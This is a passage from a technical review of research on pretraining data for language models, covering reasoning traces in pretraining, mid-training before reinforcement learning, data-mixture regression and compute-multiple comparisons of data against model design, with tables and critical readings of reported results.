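The large set raised the average by 11.4 points and the mathematics score by 28.4. All four models had the same design and compute, so these cannot explain the gains. The gains were largest on tests where the model writes out a solution. GSM8K rose from 59.7 to 82.7 per cent and MATH 500 from 34.6 to 68.4, while MMLU rose only from 61.7 to 65.9. HellaSwag and WinoGrande each fell by about a point, so general ability hardly declined.

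Akter and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than quality in pretraining, because the large set helped far more than the small one. But the small set may have helped less because its text was repeated. At 10,000 tokens per example, it has about 12 billion tokens, so filling a 200-billion-token share would take about 17 passes, compared with less than one pass through the large set.

The team trained each model only once. If they sampled the combined set in proportion to size, only 3 or 4 per cent of its reasoning text came from the small set. The model trained on the combined set still scored 8.8 points lower on MATH 500 than the one trained on the large set alone, so differences of several points on a single test may be due to chance.

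### Scores after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The team fine-tuned every model on 4.8 million reasoning examples. They then applied RL to the baseline and to the model pretrained on both sets, using questions with checkable answers. The comparison here also includes three harder tests. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options, AIME is an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and LiveCodeBench uses problems from programming contests.

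The table shows the two models' scores, in per cent, at each of the three stages. Both models were fine-tuned on the small set.

| Test | Baseline: pretraining | SFT | RL | Both sets: pretraining | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 59.7 | 81.2 | 83.8 | 85.1 | 92.8 | 93.1 |
| MATH 500 | 34.6 | 69.9 | 72.1 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 87.1 |
| AIME 2024 | – | 8.1 | 12.3 | – | 41.9 | 45.2 |
| AIME 2025 | – | 11.9 | 16.0 | – | 33.1 | 34.0 |
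| MMLU | 61.7 | 52.1 | 41.1 | 65.4 | 73.5 | 72.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32.6 | 39.5 | 36.7 | 43.6 | 55.5 | 56.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | – | 15.9 | 28.2 | – | 32.2 | 31.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | – | 10.5 | 13.2 | – | 35.6 | 32.4 |
| Average of the eight | – | 36.1 | 37.9 | – | 56.9 | 56.7 |

The model pretrained with reasoning data finished 18.7 points ahead. Its lead on AIME averages 25.4 points over the two years, although the paper's text gives 39.32 per cent. On the 2024 problems it led by 32.9 points, which means it solved about ten more of the 30 problems.

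On these eight tests, the lead narrowed slightly during RL, from 20.8 points after fine-tuning to 18.7, although Akter and colleagues write that it widens at every stage. The lead on GSM8K shrank from 25.4 points after pretraining to 9.2 after RL, and on MATH 500 from 25.0 to 15.1, partly because the stronger model was nearing the top of the scale. The lead grew at each stage only on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which account for more than a third of the final 18.7 points.

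### The catch-up test

The paper's strongest claim is that more fine-tuning cannot make up for pretraining without reasoning data. To test it, the team fine-tuned the baseline on twice as many examples. The table compares the result with the other models, which were all fine-tuned on the small set. The science column averages MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. The last column is an estimate of the total reasoning text each model was trained on in pretraining and fine-tuning, assuming 10,000 tokens per fine-tuning example.

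| Reasoning data in pretraining | Fine-tuning | Average | Mathematics | Science | Code | Following instructions | Reasoning tokens seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | normal | 29.9 | 42.8 | 35.8 | 10.5 | 30.6 | 48 billion |
| None | doubled | 34.0 | 48.1 | 40.7 | 14.6 | 32.7 | 96 billion |
| Small set | normal | 37.3 | 50.5 | 40.0 | 24.8 | 34.1 | 248 billion |
| Large set | normal | 46.7 | 60.8 | 50.7 | 28.6 | 46.8 | 248 billion |
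| Both sets | normal | 51.0 | 64.7 | 53.7 | 35.6 | 49.8 | 248 billion |

Doubling the fine-tuning data raised the baseline's average by 4.09 points, the figure given in the web summary by Akter and colleagues. The paper gives 7.39, but it measures the gain from a baseline score of 26.62, which seems to be an average over three different fine-tuning sets.

The doubled baseline still trails the model pretrained on the small set by 3.3 points. Most of that gap comes from code, which the team measured with LiveCodeBench alone. The two models are level on science and 2.5 points apart in mathematics. The baseline trails the models pretrained on the large set by 13 to 17 points.

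However, the test was uneven. Akter and colleagues frame the problem as dividing a fixed budget of reasoning data between pretraining and fine-tuning, but even the doubled baseline was trained on less than half as much reasoning text as the models it was compared with. The extra text also lacked variety, since the baseline's 9.6 million examples were about eight passes through the small set of 1.2 million, and none came from the large set in this test. The learning rate in fine-tuning was also only a sixtieth of the peak rate in pretraining, so each fine-tuning token changed the model far less.

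A rough extrapolation suggests how much the uneven budget might matter. Going from 48 to 248 billion tokens takes about 2.4 doublings. If each added 4.1 points, the baseline would reach about 39.6, ahead of the model pretrained on the small set but still 7 points behind the one pretrained on the large set. Two data points are a weak basis for this estimate, and further passes through the same examples would probably add less each time. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a model benefits from a large and varied body of worked solutions somewhere in its training, but it does not show that they must come in pretraining, because no model received the 200 billion tokens after ordinary pretraining.

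### A baseline that lost ground

The baseline's MMLU score fell from 61.7 per cent after pretraining to 52.1 after fine-tuning and 41.1 after RL, although both later stages are meant to improve a model. The score of the model pretrained on both sets rose from 65.4 to 72.9 over the same stages. The gap between the two models grew from less than 4 points after pretraining to 31.8 after RL.

The baseline probably did not lose that much knowledge. On MMLU, a base model usually only has to rate the right letter most probable, whereas a fine-tuned model has to write out an answer that a grading program can read. If the baseline could still identify the right answer to 61.7 per cent of the questions, but one in three of its responses was unreadable because it rambled, was cut off or used the wrong format, its score would fall to about 41.

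The GPQA Diamond scores also support this. After fine-tuning, the baseline scored 15.9 per cent and the model pretrained on the small set scored 8.5, both well below the 25 expected from guessing. A model that gave a readable answer every time would be unlikely to score so far below chance. The baseline was also bad at following instructions. It scored 30.6 per cent on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows requests such as a word limit, while the model pretrained on both sets scored 49.8.

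The choice of fine-tuning data may have contributed. The models pretrained with reasoning data averaged 45.0 after fine-tuning on the small set and 31.5 after fine-tuning on the large one, but their instruction-following was 11 points worse with the small set. Fine-tuning on only the longest solutions in the large set, about 2 per cent of it, produced the same trade-off. The average rose from 32.8 to 42.7, while instruction-following fell from 57.6 to 39.9. Long solutions seem to teach a model to reason at length but make it worse at presenting the result as instructed.

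Pretraining on the large set probably offset this damage. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a model that used the same set, lists multiple-choice questions with step-by-step solutions and general questions in the style of MMLU among its contents. The models pretrained on it had therefore seen many examples of reasoning that led to a lettered answer. The baseline was first trained on such long solutions in fine-tuning, and few of those were for multiple-choice questions.

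Familiarity with the format cannot explain the whole result. The baseline's mathematics scores rose with fine-tuning, so it could give readable answers, yet it still finished 15.1 points behind on MATH 500. Format also doesn't easily explain the gains straight after pretraining, because the prompts for GSM8K and MATH 500 contained solved examples whose format the model could copy. Format is a better explanation for the MMLU gap than for the mathematics gap. If the baseline had kept its original 61.7 per cent on MMLU, it would have finished 16.2 points behind instead of 18.7.

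### Mid-training Llama for reinforcement learning

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked in *OctoThinker* why RL works much better on some base models than on others. They ran the same RL on two 3-billion-parameter models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2, using about 8,000 competition problems. Qwen improved on every kind of mathematics test. Llama barely improved and got worse on GSM8K. It tended to start with an empty answer box and then repeat itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit.

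The developers of both models keep most details of their pretraining secret, so the team could not compare the data directly. Instead, they continued training Llama on 20 billion tokens of different mixes before running RL:

- MegaMath's cleaned-up Web-Pro pages made RL work much better. FineMath's strictest version helped only slightly, and the model fell back into empty boxes and repetition.
- Short worked solutions, as 10 per cent of the mix, brought no further gain after RL.
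- Long reasoning traces, also as 10 per cent, brought a large gain but made RL unstable, with sudden drops in accuracy and runaway response lengths. A more detailed prompt and a gradually rising length limit largely fixed this.
- Adding 1 per cent of ordinary instructions and replies helped in both cases.

Some of the same researchers had built MegaMath, so their ranking of the two corpora needs the same caution as other developers' rankings of their own data.

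For the final models, the team trained Llama on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web text. They then trained three versions on 20 billion more tokens each, using long reasoning traces for one, short solutions for another and a mixture for the third. The table shows the 3-billion-parameter models' scores before RL, in per cent.

| Test | Llama 3.2 3B | After 200 billion tokens | Long traces | Short solutions | Mixture |
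|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 30.5 | 56.0 | 56.1 | 63.3 | 64.4 |
| MATH 500 | 7.4 | 22.4 | 25.8 | 31.4 | 30.8 |

Before RL, the version with long traces scored lowest of the three, but after RL it matched Qwen2.5 3B and slightly beat the other two versions. In another experiment, models trained on 70 billion and 100 billion tokens of mathematical text scored about the same before RL, but the 100-billion-token model did better afterwards. A base model's benchmark score therefore may not predict how well it will do after further training. Similarly, Akter and colleagues found that adding the small set to the large one made no difference to the average score after pretraining but raised it by 4.3 points after fine-tuning.

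OctoThinker supports the idea that text seen before fine-tuning affects what RL can achieve. However, its finished models had 220 billion more tokens of training than the original Llama, and it had no control model trained on the same amount of ordinary text. The 20-billion-token runs are better evidence because they differ only in their data. They also show that a developer can add the missing material after pretraining.

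IBM reached a similar conclusion with a larger set of more than 500 experiments on models with 3 to 24 billion parameters. IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI’s reasoning power* reports that mid-training on 27 billion tokens of mathematics, code and science, followed by RL, gave average scores 29 to 42 points higher than using the same data only for RL. On MATH 500, IBM's Granite 3.3 8B, a finished base model, went from 16.9 per cent to 75.5 after mid-training and 79.5 after RL. The mid-training used about a seventh as many tokens as NVIDIA put into pretraining.

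Some of that jump reflects a change in how the models answer. Granite's average response to a MATH 500 problem grew from 120 tokens to 2,254 with mid-training. IBM's starting score for Llama 3.1 8B was 2.6 per cent, but Wang and colleagues measured 20.8 per cent for the same model with four solved examples in the prompt. The starting scores are therefore lower than what the base models could achieve, which makes the gains look larger than they are.

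### Predicting the gain from RL with chess

Testing many combinations of pretraining and RL on full-size language models would be far too expensive, so Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess instead in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from the website Lichess, writing each move as four tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on artificial reasoning traces, each listing several possible continuations of a position and then the chosen one. In RL, the models solved chess puzzles and received a reward only if every move was correct.

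The team ran 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. They found that a model's score after RL followed this pattern, as long as it was not yet close to its maximum:

score = *f*(*L*) + *b* × (log₁₀ *C* − log₁₀ *C*₀).

Here *L* is the loss on held-out games after pretraining, *C* is the compute used for RL, and *C*₀ is a fixed reference amount, 10²⁰ FLOPs. The function *f* gives the score at that reference amount, and a lower loss means a higher score. The slope *b* is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. If a model scores 40 per cent at 10²⁰ FLOPs and *b* is 5 points, it would score about 35 per cent at 10¹⁹.

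The loss after pretraining predicted the models' ranking after RL, with a rank correlation of 0.99 at the largest amount of RL compute. Models with more pretraining started RL at a higher level and improved faster, with a correlation of 0.84 between the number of pretraining tokens and the slope of improvement. Starting RL from a weakly pretrained model was a poor use of a small compute budget. According to the team's fitted formula, the share of compute that should go to RL rises as total compute grows, from about 20 per cent for a 50-million-parameter model to 28 per cent for one with 680 million.

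On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the fine-tuned model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted a correct move that previously had a probability below 5 per cent, but it also reinforced wrong moves. When the models had 16 attempts at each puzzle, RL brought little improvement, and more pretraining was often a better use of compute.

To test whether the pattern holds outside chess, Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 200 billion tokens, 70 per cent of them from Nemotron-CC-Math. They saved 14 versions, the first at 10 billion tokens, and gave each the same fine-tuning and RL on mathematics problems. Again, versions with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, and those with more pretraining improved faster.

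Like NVIDIA's experiments, these found that later training does not erase differences in pretraining. But they varied the amount of pretraining text, while NVIDIA varied its content. All the mathematics models were pretrained on the same mix, so the study cannot show whether reasoning traces make better pretraining text than mathematical web pages. The chess models saw no traces until fine-tuning and still learned to use them. The formula would also be hard to apply to two models with different mixes, since loss depends on the text used to measure it.

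### Reasoning data in recent models

NVIDIA applied the idea to its own models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a pretraining run of 25 trillion tokens that included fine-tuning-style examples in code, mathematics and science, some with answers by DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length. The run also included 4.3 million new graduate-level science questions with reasoning traces, 31.7 billion tokens in all. To make them, a large Qwen model read a scientific text, wrote a hard question inspired by it, and answered the question without seeing the text. *Nemotron 3 Super* and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) cite the front-loading experiment as the reason for including such data.

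These base models' scores fit the pattern in that experiment. Nemotron 3 Nano beats Alibaba's Qwen3 30B by 21.7 points on MATH but trails it by 2.5 on MMLU. Nemotron 3 Ultra leads four other large base models by at least 13.6 points on MATH and 9.9 on MMLU-Pro. Its lead on MMLU is only 1.3 points, and it scores lowest of the five on WinoGrande. Reasoning data would produce such a pattern, but other differences between the models could too.

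Some of the data also closely resembles the benchmark questions. For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA extracted 91 programming concepts from HumanEval's problems and had a model write about 15 million new Python exercises around them. It also generated 3.5 million multiple-choice questions modelled on practice material for MMLU. When the team repeated the last 100 billion tokens of Nemotron 3 Nano's training with 1 billion tokens of these questions included, MMLU rose only from 77.22 to 77.51 per cent, which is within the noise. But that model had already seen plenty of similar text, so the result is weak evidence of how such questions would affect a model that had seen none.

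The three Nemotron 3 reports show their pretraining mixes in charts but do not give the share of reasoning data in the text. Two other reports give figures. According to one of them, *Olmo 3*, nine sets of reasoning traces supplied 8.3 per cent of the 100 billion tokens used in mid-training, and two sets of instructions with answers supplied another 6.1 per cent.

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account. It describes Soofi S, a model that has the same design as Nemotron 3 Nano and relies heavily on NVIDIA's open data. In the main phase of pretraining, about 20 trillion tokens, 10.4 per cent of the data was reasoning data and 3.5 per cent was fine-tuning-style data. In the next 6.6 trillion tokens, the shares were 11.8 and 8.5 per cent. Together the two categories made up about 15 per cent of the run,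 or some 4 trillion tokens, although the reasoning category is broad and includes rewritten encyclopedia articles.

Soofi S also shows a risk of putting questions and answers into pretraining. The team added reworded training questions from 25 standard benchmarks, which made up only about 0.05 per cent of the second-phase mix. It later disclosed contamination in four of these sets, and its published averages leave out a group of benchmarks that it had to withdraw.

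## How much reasoning text to include, and when

Akter and colleagues compared a pretraining mix with 20 per cent reasoning data against one with none, so their experiment cannot show whether 5 or 50 per cent would have worked better. In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the share of tokens from worked solutions between 0 and 100 per cent in steps of 10, and filled the rest with mathematical web pages from FineMath. They trained models of the Olmo 3 design with 150 million parameters on 10 billion tokens each.

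The solutions came from MathLake, a collection of mathematical reasoning data, and totaled only 277 million tokens, so the team repeated them to fill the larger shares. The table gives the loss on solutions to GSM8K's test problems, measured without solved examples in the prompt. The share and the size of the set determine the number of passes over it.

| Share of worked solutions | Passes through the solutions | Loss on GSM8K solutions |
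|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 0 | 1.785 |
| 10 per cent | 4 | 1.613 |
| 20 per cent | 7 | 1.608 |
| 30 per cent | 11 | 1.674 |
| 40 per cent | 14 | 1.689 |
| 50 per cent | 18 | 1.768 |
| 70 per cent | 25 | 2.035 |
| 90 per cent | 32 | 2.402 |
| 100 per cent | 36 | 7.513 |

The best mix raised the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token from 17 to 20 per cent. Nearly all of that gain came from the first 10 per cent of reasoning text in the mix, and increasing the share to 20 per cent made a negligible difference. With 50 per cent reasoning text, the benefit had almost disappeared.

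Repetition explains much of the decline. The model trained on solutions alone memorised its 277 million tokens. Its loss on them reached 0.2, which means that it typically gave the next token a probability of about 82 per cent. On GSM8K the equivalent figure was 0.05 per cent, and the loss there rose throughout training.

However, the number of passes rose only from 32 to 36 between the last two rows, while the loss tripled. Including even a tenth of ordinary mathematical pages in the mix seems to have kept the model from becoming so overconfident. The increase in loss may also exaggerate the damage, since a few tokens with a probability near zero can raise the average loss without making many more answers wrong.

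The best share of 20 per cent is therefore specific to this set of solutions and this length of training. NVIDIA's large reasoning set filled the same share of a much longer run without repetition. Huang and colleagues also used a tiny model and measured loss instead of the share of problems solved. They did not fine-tune their models, although fine-tuning changed the size of the gains in NVIDIA's experiment.

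Training on reasoning text alone can sometimes work. *SWE-PreTrain* (Chai, 2026) trained models from scratch only on traces of coding agents, which are records of a model running commands and editing files to complete a programming task. On 91 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, a model with 905 million parameters solved 34 and one with 22.8 million solved 3 (both parameter counts exclude token embeddings). The test tasks are the same kind of work as the traces, so the result doesn't show what such a model could do outside programming.

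### Single facts and chains of facts

Huang and colleagues also offer a theory of why a mixture beats either kind of text alone. A worked solution shows the model how to combine facts, but it uses many tokens and may cover only some of the facts the model will need. Plain statements cover more facts but give no practice in combining them. When the number of tokens is fixed, including more of one kind of text leaves less room for the other.

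They tested this in an invented world of 32 people and 32 kinds of relation, which gives 1,024 facts. A single-fact text states one of them, such as who a person's assessor is. A reasoning text contains a question that combines facts, such as who the trainer of that person's assessor is, and works through each step. Every fact appeared on its own in the training text, but the team kept some facts out of all the reasoning texts. They then tested the 12-million-parameter models on chains that included at least one of those facts. In every setting they show, a mixture gave higher accuracy than either kind of text alone, and the best mixture for four-step chains had a larger share of single-fact texts than the best mixture for chains of two or three steps.

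For a simplified model, they derived the best weight to put on single facts:

best weight = 1 / (2 − *z* + √(*z*² − *z* + 1)),

where *z* is the length of the chains multiplied by the share of facts that the reasoning texts cover. If chains have two steps and cover half the facts, *z* is 1 and the best weight is 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.50. With chains of four steps and the same coverage, *z* is 2 and the best weight is 1 / √3, or 0.58. With eight steps it is 0.62. The formula never gives less than a third or more than two-thirds.

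The proof shows where these numbers come from. Early in training, the model's progress in using an uncovered fact inside a chain is proportional to

*w* × (1 − *w*) × (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*z*),

where *w* is the weight on single facts. The factor *w* is there because the model can learn an uncovered fact only from single-fact texts, and 1 − *w* because it practises later steps only in reasoning texts. The last factor measures how well the model knows the facts that the reasoning texts do cover, since practice in combining facts achieves little before the model has learned them. Both kinds of text teach the covered facts, but reasoning texts do so at 1/*z* of the strength.

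When *z* is 1, the last factor is always 1, and *w*(1 − *w*) is largest at *w* = 1/2. When *z* is 2, the expression is proportional to *w* − *w*³, which is largest at *w* = 1/√3.

The training data needs more statements of single facts when reasoning chains are longer, because the training objective averages over all the steps in a chain. Each step of an eight-step chain gets an eighth of the chain's weight, so the model learns any one fact only weakly from the chain. The data also needs more of these statements when the reasoning texts cover more facts, because each fact then gets less weight.

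The formula cannot set the mix for a real model. Its weight applies to the two kinds of error in the training objective, not to shares of tokens. It assumes a simplified one-layer model, a short period of training and a very large number of facts. In the experiment with real mathematical text, the best mix had 80 per cent web pages, outside the range the formula allows. Web pages are also not single facts, since many of FineMath's pages contain worked examples.

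There is also little evidence that the theory's trends hold for real text. Huang and colleagues limited some runs to a quarter, a half or three-quarters of the MathLake solutions. In others they used only the easier or the harder half, because harder problems have longer solutions (680 tokens at difficulty level 9, compared with 258 at level 1). They report that the best "mixing ratio" rose with both the size of the pool and the difficulty, and call this consistent with the theory.

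The result is consistent with the theory only if the ratio means the share of FineMath. If it means the share of worked solutions, which they varied in the main experiment, the result contradicts the theory. At least the effect of pool size then has a simpler explanation, which is that a larger pool needs less repetition, so the model can use more of it. They also tried only three shares in these runs, 10, 20 and 30 per cent.

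### Introducing reasoning text early or late

In a separate test, Huang and colleagues fixed the amount of reasoning text at 20 per cent of all tokens and varied when they introduced it. Each run lasted 10,000 steps and began with FineMath alone.

| Solutions start at step | Share of solutions from then on | Final loss on GSM8K solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 per cent | 1.744 |
| 2,000 | 25 per cent | 1.754 |
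| 4,000 | 33 per cent | 1.771 |
| 6,000 | 50 per cent | 1.853 |
| 8,000 | 100 per cent | 2.411 |

The loss got worse with every delay, and the team recommends mixing in reasoning data from the start. But a later start also meant a higher concentration of reasoning data, because the same number of tokens had to fit into fewer steps. The run that started mixing at step 8,000 trained on only solutions for its last 2,000 steps, which the main experiment had shown to be harmful.

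Waiting until step 4,000 made the result worse by only 0.027. A mix with the same 20 per cent share reached 1.744 in this table and 1.608 in the main experiment, an unexplained gap five times as large. The test is therefore reasonable evidence that waiting doesn't help, but weak evidence that starting early helps much.

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (Baek, Monti and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test, although its specialised text was not reasoning traces. The team, at the data company DatologyAI, used three collections of about 300 million tokens each, covering music in symbolic notation, chemistry and mathematical proofs. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, of which one collection supplied between 0 and 5 per cent. At 5 per cent, the collection was repeated about 33 times. They then fine-tuned every model on the same collection until its loss on unseen text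 from that field stopped falling.

Early mixing lowered the final loss by 2.0 per cent for music, 1.5 per cent for proofs and 0.8 per cent for chemistry. To reach the same loss, models without early mixing needed 1.75 times as many pretraining tokens for music, 1.56 times as many for proofs and 1.40 times as many for chemistry. For proofs, the 1-billion-parameter model with early mixing beat a 3-billion-parameter model without it. Accuracy on a four-choice version of MATH rose by up to 6 points.

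This comparison is fairer than NVIDIA's catch-up test, in which the baseline saw less than half as much reasoning text as the models it was compared with. Here the baseline was fine-tuned on the specialised text for as many passes as helped, and it still fell short. It began to overfit (its loss on unseen text rose) after about five passes. A model that had seen the text 33 times in pretraining overfitted less in fine-tuning than one that had not. Baek and colleagues think the surrounding general text in pretraining prevents memorisation. Mixing 10 or 20 per cent of general text into the fine-tuning helped the baseline but did not close the gap.

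The best share depended on the length of training. For music, 10 per cent gave the lowest loss in runs below 30 billion tokens, and 2 per cent was best beyond 240 billion. Baek and colleagues describe the loss on unseen text as

loss = *A* × *T*^(−*a*) + *C* + *G* × *T*^*g*,

where *T* is the number of pretraining tokens and the other symbols are positive constants for a given share. The first two terms are the loss on the training text, which falls as training continues. The last term is the gap between seen and unseen text, which grows with repetition, though ever more slowly because *g* is below 1. After fitting the formula to runs with shares up to 5 per cent, the team correctly predicted that a 10 per cent mix would start to overfit at around 70 billion tokens, or about 23 passes.

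Sedova, Seto and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, reach a similar figure from more than 2,000 training runs at Apple. They found that a model can use scarce text 15 to 20 times if it is mixed with general text. Other developers' rule of about four passes applies to repeating an entire data set. Huang and colleagues' best mix makes seven passes through the solutions, well within the Apple team's limit.

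Baek and colleagues advise developers to include specialised text "as early in training as possible", but in one of their experiments, with only 30 million tokens of music, adding it late worked better. They trained on 180 billion tokens of general text, then mixed in 1 per cent of music for the last 20 billion. They blame the failure of the early mix on too much repetition. Yet the late mix and the smallest early one, 0.1 per cent throughout, both go through the music about seven times, so the timing itself seems to matter for very small collections.

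### Setting the whole mix by regression

Raising the share of reasoning text in a pretraining mixture leaves less room for other kinds of text, and trying every combination at full scale is impossible. *RegMix* (2024) instead trains a small model, with about 1 million parameters, on each of several hundred random mixtures. It then fits a regression that predicts the loss from the shares in a mixture, and uses those predictions to search for the best one.

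A simple case with made-up numbers shows how the regression works. Suppose a developer trains three small models with 10, 20 and 40 per cent mathematics, and they score 20, 26 and 26 on a test. The curve through these points is

score = 10 + 120*m* − 200*m*²,

where *m* is the share of mathematics. It peaks at 30 per cent mathematics with a predicted score of 28, although the developer never trained that mix. The squared term is essential. If the formula were only a weighted sum of the shares, the highest prediction would always be a mix made entirely of the single best ingredient, a recipe that failed badly when Huang and colleagues tried it with worked solutions.

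*RegMix* assumes that if one mixture beats another in tiny models trained on little text, it will also do so in large models trained on much more. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) points out that the method's users therefore judge the regression mainly by whether it ranks mixtures in the right order, and less by how accurately it predicts the loss.

The Marin team applies a similar method on a much larger scale, with a regression over 200 buckets of text sorted by topic and quality, and uses benchmark scores instead of loss. A draft of the team's code, *Domain-Phase Data Mixture Swarm Experiments*, calls the experiments "RegMix-like" and adds separate phases of training and repeated passes. To define the topics, Marin (2026) grouped documents into 5,000 clusters by similarity and merged these into 40. According to Held, the team set the quality thresholds separately for prose, code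 and mathematics, so programs and essays don't compete for the top level.

Marin's roughly 1,000 small training runs amount to only about five per bucket. A curve like the one above, with a term for every bucket and every pair of buckets, would need about 20,000 coefficients. There are too few runs to estimate that many, so any regression on this data has to ignore most interactions between buckets or assume they are small. That simplification may cause serious errors, since in DeepSeek's experiments code helped mathematics when it came first and hurt when the two were mixed.

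Ai2, the institute that develops Olmo, studied how to set up such experiments. Using 1-billion-parameter models, 24 topics and 52 tests, it found that the number of runs a developer needs grows in proportion to the number of topics, and that very small models give noisy results. It recommends a log-linear regression as the default.

The regression guided the mixture weights for Marin's 535-billion-parameter model, whose training text included agent traces, code and scientific data (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, reports an update to the data mix and a second phase of it during the run, which finished on 5 November 2026 after 18 trillion tokens. *RegMix-D* (2026) makes such changes part of the method by using the regression to plan a new mixture at each of several points in training.

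Other developers limit how far the regression can move the mix. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, the developers of the coding model Laguna XS.2 sampled mixtures around one they had designed by hand, fitted a separate regression for each group of abilities, and added practical constraints before searching for the best mix.

*Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that no method guarantees that results from small test models will hold for mixtures that nobody trained or for far larger models. Scarce text is one reason the jump in scale is risky. In a trial run of 1 billion tokens, a 5 per cent share drawn from a 300-million-token collection is 50 million tokens, with no repetition. In an 18-trillion-token run, the same share would take 3,000 passes through the collection. A mix that looks best in short runs can therefore give far too much weight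 to small, high-quality sources, such as collections of worked solutions, unless the developer caps repetition.

The regression can also undervalue reasoning text when the trial models are small. Cohere's 470-million-parameter models solved fewer than 5% of GSM8K problems, so a trial run at that size can barely show an improvement in step-by-step problem solving.

### Tuning the mix to the tests

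If the regression predicts benchmark scores, the mix it recommends will favour text that resembles the benchmarks, even after copies of the test questions are removed. Any copies that remain make this worse, because a bucket containing leaked answers can raise the scores of the trial runs, and the regression would then give that bucket more weight. In its retrospective on an earlier 32-billion-parameter model, for example, Marin reports finding GSM8K contamination in the mathematics part of the mix.

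*Organize the Web* (2025) measured how much of a benchmark gain can come from the mix of topics and formats alone. The team sorted web pages by topic and format and found the mixture that was best for MMLU. FineWeb-Edu's filter favoured much the same kinds of page. Copying that filter's mixture, without its choice of individual pages, kept up to 84 per cent of its gain. This worked considerably worse for DCLM's filter, which seems to pick better pages within each category.

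Using FineWeb-Edu instead of unfiltered text raised average accuracy from 51.6 to 54.2 per cent, and adjusting the mixture on top of it added another 2.0 points, for 56.2. A gain from adjusting the mixture is misleading when the developer reports it on the same tests used to set the weights.

A developer can check for this by using one group of tests to choose the mix and another to report results. The second group has to be a different kind of test, because a mix tuned to MMLU would probably also do well on ARC, which covers many of the same school subjects.

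## Data against model design: the 2019 to 2025 comparison

Most of the experiments so far train the same model on different texts. They show that better data can raise scores on at least some benchmarks at equal compute. Developers and forecasters often confuse this with the stronger claims that better data is equivalent to a certain multiple of compute, and that it accounts for a certain share of the progress in language models over the past several years. The multiple depends on the test and the length of the training run. Estimating the share also requires measuring how much model design and compute improved over the same years.

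*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, proposed separating the effects of data and design by training an old and a new model recipe on both old and new data with the same compute. Millidge expected most of the gain to come from the data. He noted that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design as Llama 2 but scores far higher. He thought this was mainly because Qwen3's training text is much closer to what benchmarks test. In September 2026, Patel and Han published a larger version of this experiment, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*.

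### Reading a compute multiple off two curves

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a compute multiple. If an old method needs compute *C* to reach some score and a new method needs only *C* / *f*, the new method's compute multiple at *C* is *f*. The method can be a model design, a training procedure or a body of text.

Suppose a developer trains models on an old and a new corpus at four compute budgets and gets these scores (the numbers are made up):

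| Compute in FLOPs | Old corpus | New corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 × 10¹⁷ | 31 | 37 |
| 10¹⁸ | 34 | 41 |
| 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 | 45 |
| 10¹⁹ | 40 | 49 |

At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the new corpus gains 9 points. To find the multiple, the developer estimates the compute at which the new corpus reaches the old corpus's 40 points. A score of 40 is three-quarters of the way from 37 to 41, which corresponds to about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs on a logarithmic scale. The multiple is 10¹⁹ / (7.5 × 10¹⁷), or about 13.

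The compute multiple depends on the starting point. The old corpus scores 37 with 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs and the new one reaches the same score with a tenth of the compute, so the multiple there is 10. The multiple is also sensitive to noise. The new corpus gains 8 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so an error of 1 point changes the multiple by a factor of 10^(1/8), or 1.33, and the estimate of 13 could be anywhere from 10 to 18. If the new corpus gained only 2 points per tenfold increase, the same error would change the multiple by a factor of 3.2.

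Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat *f* as a function of compute. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design is equivalent to using 1.1 times as much compute at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 4 times as much at 10²⁵.

### Seven recipes and seven corpora

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han picked one open model recipe and one open corpus. A recipe includes the model's design, optimizer and learning-rate schedule. The recipes run from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo 2 in 2025, and the corpora run from OpenWebText to Ultra-FineWeb.

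They trained combinations of these from scratch at five budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOPs, with at least three runs for each point on their curves. A larger model can train on fewer tokens with the same compute, so they tried different model sizes at each budget and used the loss on held-out text from the same corpus to find the best balance. Every model used the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. They compared the finished models by their average score on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

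At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, changing from the 2019 to the 2025 corpus was equivalent to using 12.0 times the compute, and changing the recipe was equivalent to using 3.7 times. Patel and Han summarise this as 3.24 times more efficiency gained from data than from model design. Because these gains multiply, doublings are a fairer unit for comparing them. Data contributed 3.6 doublings and the recipe 1.9, so data supplied about two-thirds of the total.

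They also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus once each, at 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and fitted the formula

score = average + recipe effect + corpus effect.

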